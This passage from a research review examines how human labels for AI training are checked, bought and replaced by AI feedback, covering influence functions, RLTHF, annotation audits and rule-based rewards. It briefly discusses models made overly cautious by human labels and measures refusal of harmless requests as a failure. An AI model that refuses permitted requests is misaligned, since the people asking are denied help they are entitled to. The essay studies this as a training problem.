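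Like MACE, these methods can flag a correct label as wrong when most raters make the same mistake. If most raters choose the reassuring answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, the label from the one rater who knew better will look like the error.

These results date from 2017 to 2020, and most come from image classifiers trained for many epochs. Pleiss and colleagues trained for 150 epochs when they compared detection methods. Researchers in the more recent tests trained their reward models for two or four, which leaves far fewer epochs to average over. The margin is easy to adapt to reward models because a preference pair has only two possible labels. It becomes the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one.

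### Tests with language models

Min and colleagues tested influence functions on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They took 15,000 Anthropic-HH pairs and flipped some labels to imitate two common biases, a preference for long answers (6.6% of labels) and a preference for flattering ones (4.2%). They measured each pair's influence on the loss over a small validation set of trusted pairs, rather than on its own loss, and flagged the pairs that increased the validation loss. To make this practical, they compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

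Each detector's score is how often it ranks a flipped pair as more suspicious than an untouched one, so guessing scores 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. Detectors based on the reward model's confidence in each label, which are closely related to Data Maps, scored only about 0.6.

They then ran the method on the original labels and had people check the 100 most suspicious pairs. Of these, 47 were mislabelled, 38 were correct and 15 were ties. That is more than three times as many errors as in the random sample, so the method would save a lot of checking. It is not accurate enough to correct labels by itself, since flipping all 100 would have fixed 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong.

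The results also depend heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but pairs from a different dataset reduced the score for length from 0.80 to 0.62. To find labels that favored length, Min and colleagues built a set in which the better answers were short. A team therefore has to suspect a particular bias before looking for it this way.

Language models can also check labels directly. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four models, each with four prompts, to relabel datasets that record whether one text is consistent with another. Two of the researchers then reviewed the labels that differed from the models' answers, without seeing which answer came from the dataset and which from the models. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels, depending on the dataset. When the models' combined confidence was above 95%, they were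 right in more than two thirds of the disagreements. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

Nahum and colleagues accepted every label on which the models and the original raters agreed, so they would have missed any mistake that both made. Their task also has answers that a reader can check against the text, which many preference pairs lack. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4 to relabel all of Anthropic-HH, asking it about each pair four times. They discarded pairs on which its judgments split two to two, but an even split could mean either that the answers are equally good or that GPT-4 is a poor judge of them. They also found pairs in which the two answers were identical or one was empty, which a simple script could have caught.

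*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to choose which pairs of answers people should label. A language model first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on the results. They then rank the pairs by the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The scores strongly support the labels at the top of the ranking and strongly contradict those at the very bottom, which RLTHF flips automatically. People label a batch of pairs just above the flipped ones, where the reward model is less certain. The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and the labels that the previous model supported most strongly, and repeat the cycle.

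On Anthropic-HH, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs by hand produced about a sixteenth of the gain on Anthropic-HH and a fifth on the summaries. Without human labels, the cycle made almost no progress. Xu and colleagues conclude that RLTHF matches full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the effort.

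However, no new raters took part. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all of the original human labels, flipped those that didn't match its predictions (25% of Anthropic-HH and 20% of the summaries), and treated the result as the truth. RLTHF used these labels wherever it needed a human one. They offer some evidence that the flips helped, since language models trained on the flipped labels did better than those trained on the originals when another AI model judged them. But the simulated human always gave the label counted as correct, and a reward model had already shaped those labels.

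Xu and colleagues flipped the labels because the original raters' mistakes were mixed in with the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Real raters would probably make more mistakes on these pairs than on a random sample. A team may therefore need several raters for each pair, so the 6 to 7% is best read as a lower limit on the human labelling needed.

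## How the argument has been received and tested since 2024

Weng's post has drawn little public discussion. One reader's notes on it are mostly extracts. Citations, course listings and comments by named researchers are hard to find, and nobody seems to have published a rebuttal. This is weak evidence that the post had little influence, since people who learn from a technical blog seldom write about it. Weng's July 2026 post on self-improving AI drew more attention, and the newsletter Latent Space called it "widely referenced".

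Others have made the same case independently. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, told a conference of public opinion researchers that labelling is a form of measurement and deserves as much care as a survey. They quoted the same line about model work as Weng but did not cite her post.

Their course also includes an experiment on task design, a kind of measurement that Weng's post lacks. Raters labelled text using five different designs and, depending on the design, called 52% to 59% of it offensive and 27% to 34% hate speech. Models trained on the different label sets varied by two to three percentage points in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to texts with and without the label. That is about as much as MACE gained over a majority vote in its best test on real data. The design of a labelling task can therefore matter as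 much as the algorithm that merges the answers, although Weng gives the algorithms far more space.

### How much care published datasets get

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 314 of them, people had created, labelled or checked the data. Klie and colleagues judged the quality control excellent in about 25% of these papers, good in 45% and subpar in 30%. Subpar meant that the paper reported, at most, merging several raters' labels. Most of the specific practices they recommend were uncommon:

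| Practice | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Measuring agreement between raters | 52% |
| Running a pilot study | 22% |
| Training raters | 18% |
| Estimating the share of wrong labels | 18% |
| Using gold questions | 9% |

Only three papers used a probabilistic method of the kind Weng reviews, and the one that used MACE did so only to filter out spammers. Majority vote was the most common way to merge labels, but 46% of the labelling papers didn't make the merging method clear.

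Even the teams that estimated an error rate often checked too few labels. The median sample was 200 items, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way if 5% of the labels are wrong. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500. They cite TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations named in a sentence. Its creators checked 300 items and estimated that about 6.7% were wrong, but a later team checked every item and found 23.9%. Chance can't explain so large a gap, even with a sample of 300. Either the first sample was unrepresentative or the two teams applied different standards, and a larger sample wouldn't necessarily have fixed either problem.

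A second audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), examined how 1,603 papers described 2,667 labelling tasks. The papers were published at leading language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025. They explained how raters were recruited for 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and released guidelines for 34.1%. Reporting improved steadily until 2021 and more slowly after that, even though the conferences introduced a checklist in 2022 that asked authors about their data. Papers gave the least detail when they used human judgments to evaluate models, although their main conclusions often rest on those judgments.

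The audits agree closely on rater training, but both measure only what papers report. Klie and colleagues suspect that many teams trained their raters without mentioning it. But both samples probably make the field look better than it is, since one favored popular datasets and the other favored papers that emphasise their human data. The quality ratings for all 591 papers in the first audit are also a single author's judgment.

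Weng's impression that everyone would rather do model work is only partly right about people who prepare data for language models. In *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (2024), participants unanimously named data quality as their biggest challenge, but they mostly judged it by intuition. One said, "I eyeball data." Another described the modelling side's attitude as "we assume that the data team has fixed everything".

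Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, object that AI developers rarely treat human ratings as measurements with systematic errors. One such error comes from differences in raters' severity. Suppose a harsh rater gives answer A 5 out of 10, and a lenient rater gives answer B 7. Both also rate answer C, which the harsh rater gives 4 and the lenient one gives 7. If that three-point gap is typical, the lenient rater would have given A about 8, so A is probably better than B. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend models from educational testing that estimate severity and quality together. These models require raters to score some of the same items, which a team has to arrange before collection starts.

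### Buying preference data

Neither audit covers the private data that companies use to train their leading models. Lambert describes the market for that data as a practitioner in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF. A small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. The buyer and seller first agree on detailed instructions. They use the early batches to refine the task, and the buyer expects to discard more of that data than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

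The timing is tight because preference pairs work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. If the buyer's training software isn't ready, the answers become outdated as the model changes. Lambert thinks companies have probably "wasted" millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. His account supports Weng's emphasis on execution and shows that good labels can be useless if the model team isn't prepared for them.

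Outsiders can't check how well the companies do this work. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 came with fully open human preference data and a description of how its makers collected it. Many new teams avoid the expense by using AI feedback or existing reward models.

Anthropic also chose to do less checking. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), its 2022 team let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The team banned a few people for very poor work but, unlike OpenAI, didn't filter raters by agreement. It hoped that a larger, more varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. The project produced Anthropic-HH, in which later relabellers reversed about a quarter of the pairs they checked. Some of those reversals may reflect raters' freedom to use their own definitions rather than careless work. Anthropic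 still trained a useful assistant on the data, so extra checking isn't always worthwhile.

### How much human data contributes to progress

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much in 2024 as the computing power used to train that year's leading models. They calculated the labelling cost by adding up the estimated revenues of companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and the computing cost by adding up the reported costs of the final training runs for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B.

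The two totals don't cover the same activity. The revenues include the labelling companies' earnings from other customers, while the computing total leaves out earlier experiments, research and data centre construction. Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold in a year, largely because of Mercor. That figure can't describe total spending, because Mercor was too small for its growth to multiply the industry's total by 88. Its revenue was around $100 million, while Scale AI alone earned about $870 million in 2024.

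Zhu and Kang's case studies rely on an assumed price for human labelling. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing and used about 140,000 training examples. At the assumed $100 an example, human labelling would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. However, Zhu and Kang don't show that MiniMax paid people to label those examples. If it didn't, the case shows how much a company can save by avoiding human labels.

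An AI safety researcher has argued that this spending matters much less than its size suggests. The researcher estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company had fixed its spending on expert-made examples and labels at about $100 million a year, but there is no published calculation behind that figure. The researcher assumes that companies spend far more on researchers and experiments, that better AI models can increasingly produce the data themselves, and that skills learned in one subject carry over to others. The researcher also argues that most labelling requires sound general judgment rather than more expertise than the model has.

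Both estimates can be right. If a company spent $100 million on labels, $30 million on a final training run, and $1 billion on researchers and experiments, labels would cost more than three times as much as the final run but make up only 9% of the total. Neither estimate measures how much worse the model would be with less careful labels, which is what Weng's argument depends on.

The sceptical argument also distinguishes buying data from research on how to produce it. Paying raters to rate another 10,000 pairs is buying data, while finding out which task design gives better labels is research. Much of what Weng calls careful execution is closer to research, so it could remain valuable even if buying more labels adds little. But this research doesn't always involve looking closely at examples. The FineWeb team could improve its filtered collection of web text with almost no understanding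 of individual documents.

### Where AI feedback replaces raters

The 2026 reporting audit relied on AI labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues first had people record the details of 72 labelling tasks, which took about €6,300 of staff time, or €88 a task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then processed 2,667 tasks for €8,300, or about €3 each. The human-labelled tasks were needed to check how reliable Gemini's labels were. Its answers matched the agreed human ones 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time.

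Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, applied the same division of labour at OpenAI, with Weng among the ten authors. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests politely and answer harmless ones. Raters without precise instructions had been a problem, because their labels could make a model overly cautious or judgmental. Each change of policy could also require expensive relabelling. The new method works in four steps:

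1. People write rules for good behaviour, such as "refusals should not be judgmental".
2. They turn the rules into simple statements that are true or false of an answer.
3. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. A formula combines the probabilities into a score, which is added to the reward model's score during training.

Suppose an answer earns 1 point for declining a harmful request and loses 0.5 for sounding judgmental. The grader assigns a 95% probability that each of two answers declines, and a 90% probability that the first sounds judgmental, compared with 10% for the second. The first scores 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 and the second 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so training favors the second answer. People still label a small set of answers, and the team uses those labels to tune the grader's instructions.

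The method had an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. F1 here combines how often a model avoids unsafe answers with how often it avoids refusing harmless requests. A model that never gave an unsafe answer but refused 15% of harmless requests would score about 92.

Mu and colleagues blame the human data's weaknesses on imprecise instructions, and their own rules are much more precise. Human raters who followed the same rules might have closed some of the gap, so this result doesn't show that the grader judges better than people do. The method is prescriptive labelling with a model as the rater, so it still depends on task design, the first of Weng's three steps.

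A grader is also a single rater whose mistakes affect every answer it scores. If it hasn't learned that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, repeating the grading won't help, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the ratings share. Eckman and colleagues warn that language models share some biases with human raters, such as a preference for the first option. Xu and colleagues add that the quality of AI feedback depends on the wording of the prompt and the difficulty of the task.

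Combining people and models brings a different risk. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses labels that people have verified to guide a model's labelling of preference pairs. In other projects, people mainly check what a model has already labelled, which is faster but can make them too trusting. In an example from Eckman and colleagues, a table lists a company's emissions as 533, the AI reports 523, and the rater must judge whether the AI is right. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, concludes that people are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it. A team could measure this tendency by planting wrong suggestions, just as it plants gold questions.

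### What people still do in current training

Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 discussion between Lambert and a colleague, describes how far training has moved from the human-led method behind the first ChatGPT:

| Part of training | InstructGPT, 2022 | Leading open models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers to imitate | Mostly written by people | Mostly generated by models |
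| Judging which answer is better | Mostly people | Mostly models, probably with some human labels |
| Main source of rewards | A reward model trained on human comparisons | Often automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct |

Several of the 2026 recipes first train separate specialist models, for example in maths and coding, then train one general model to match them. Lambert's view of human preference data is partly a guess, because companies don't disclose how much they use. In *Preference Data*, he writes that the main uses of human data today, apart from preference data, are writing training questions and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

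Automatic checks work well where a program can test for success. A program can confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with "g", but not that the poem is good. The answer to the warfarin question can be checked only partly this way. A rule can require a warning about the drug interaction, but a person has to know that the rule is needed and decide how much reassurance is appropriate.

In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) turned to the software that manages a model's tools, memory and workflow. When announcing the post, she wrote that this software would probably develop towards self-improvement and automated research. According to a summary of the announcement, she expects that specifying goals and context will remain necessary even after models take over the methods of improvement. Specifying goals and context resembles task design more than labelling.

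### Who is responsible for bad labels

Many of the methods in Weng's post are meant to find mistakes in raters' answers. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, argue that researchers often cause those mistakes. They imagine a team that asks raters only for "a good output from a chatbot" and gets inconsistent answers. Better raters wouldn't solve this, because nobody has told them what "good" means. In a second case, raters use ChatGPT after the team has clearly told them not to, and the raters are at fault. Fault can be harder to assign in real cases. A rater with vague instructions might use ChatGPT in good faith, thinking it the obvious way to find good chatbot answers.

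Zhu and Rzeszotarski's real examples include SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its creators wanted varied questions and told raters to use their own words. But the passages all followed a similar pattern, and the raters had little reason to be creative, so many questions were formulaic. Zhu and Rzeszotarski recommend comparing the freedom a team means to give raters with the freedom the task actually gives them. Their position paper doesn't measure how often researchers are to blame for poor data. In a talk reported by AIhub, Lora Aroyo, who co-wrote *Truth Is a Lie*, made the stronger claim that raters often get the blame for poor data but are rarely at fault.

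Munir and colleagues object that labelling projects treat raters as interchangeable. Teams select them for speed, past accuracy and agreement with others, and overlook what each one knows from experience. Raters who fear losing pay may also guess what the client wants instead of giving their own view. Such guessing undermines the case for pooling labels, because raters who are all trying to match the client's answer no longer make independent errors.

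Their review is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Only 55 of its 346 papers come from ACL and NeurIPS, the two most technical of the seven conferences it covers. Most of the rest come from conferences on human-computer interaction or the social effects of technology, where researchers are more likely to study such problems.

Weng's post answers part of this criticism. She puts task design first, asks for training and regular feedback, and presents disagreement as something a team may want to preserve. Her section on jury learning describes a system in which the choice of raters matters. But she doesn't discuss pay or the pressure to agree, and she offers little help in telling a bad rater from a bad guideline. If a vague guideline led raters to answer inconsistently, MACE would lower its estimates of their reliability without identifying the guideline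 as the cause.
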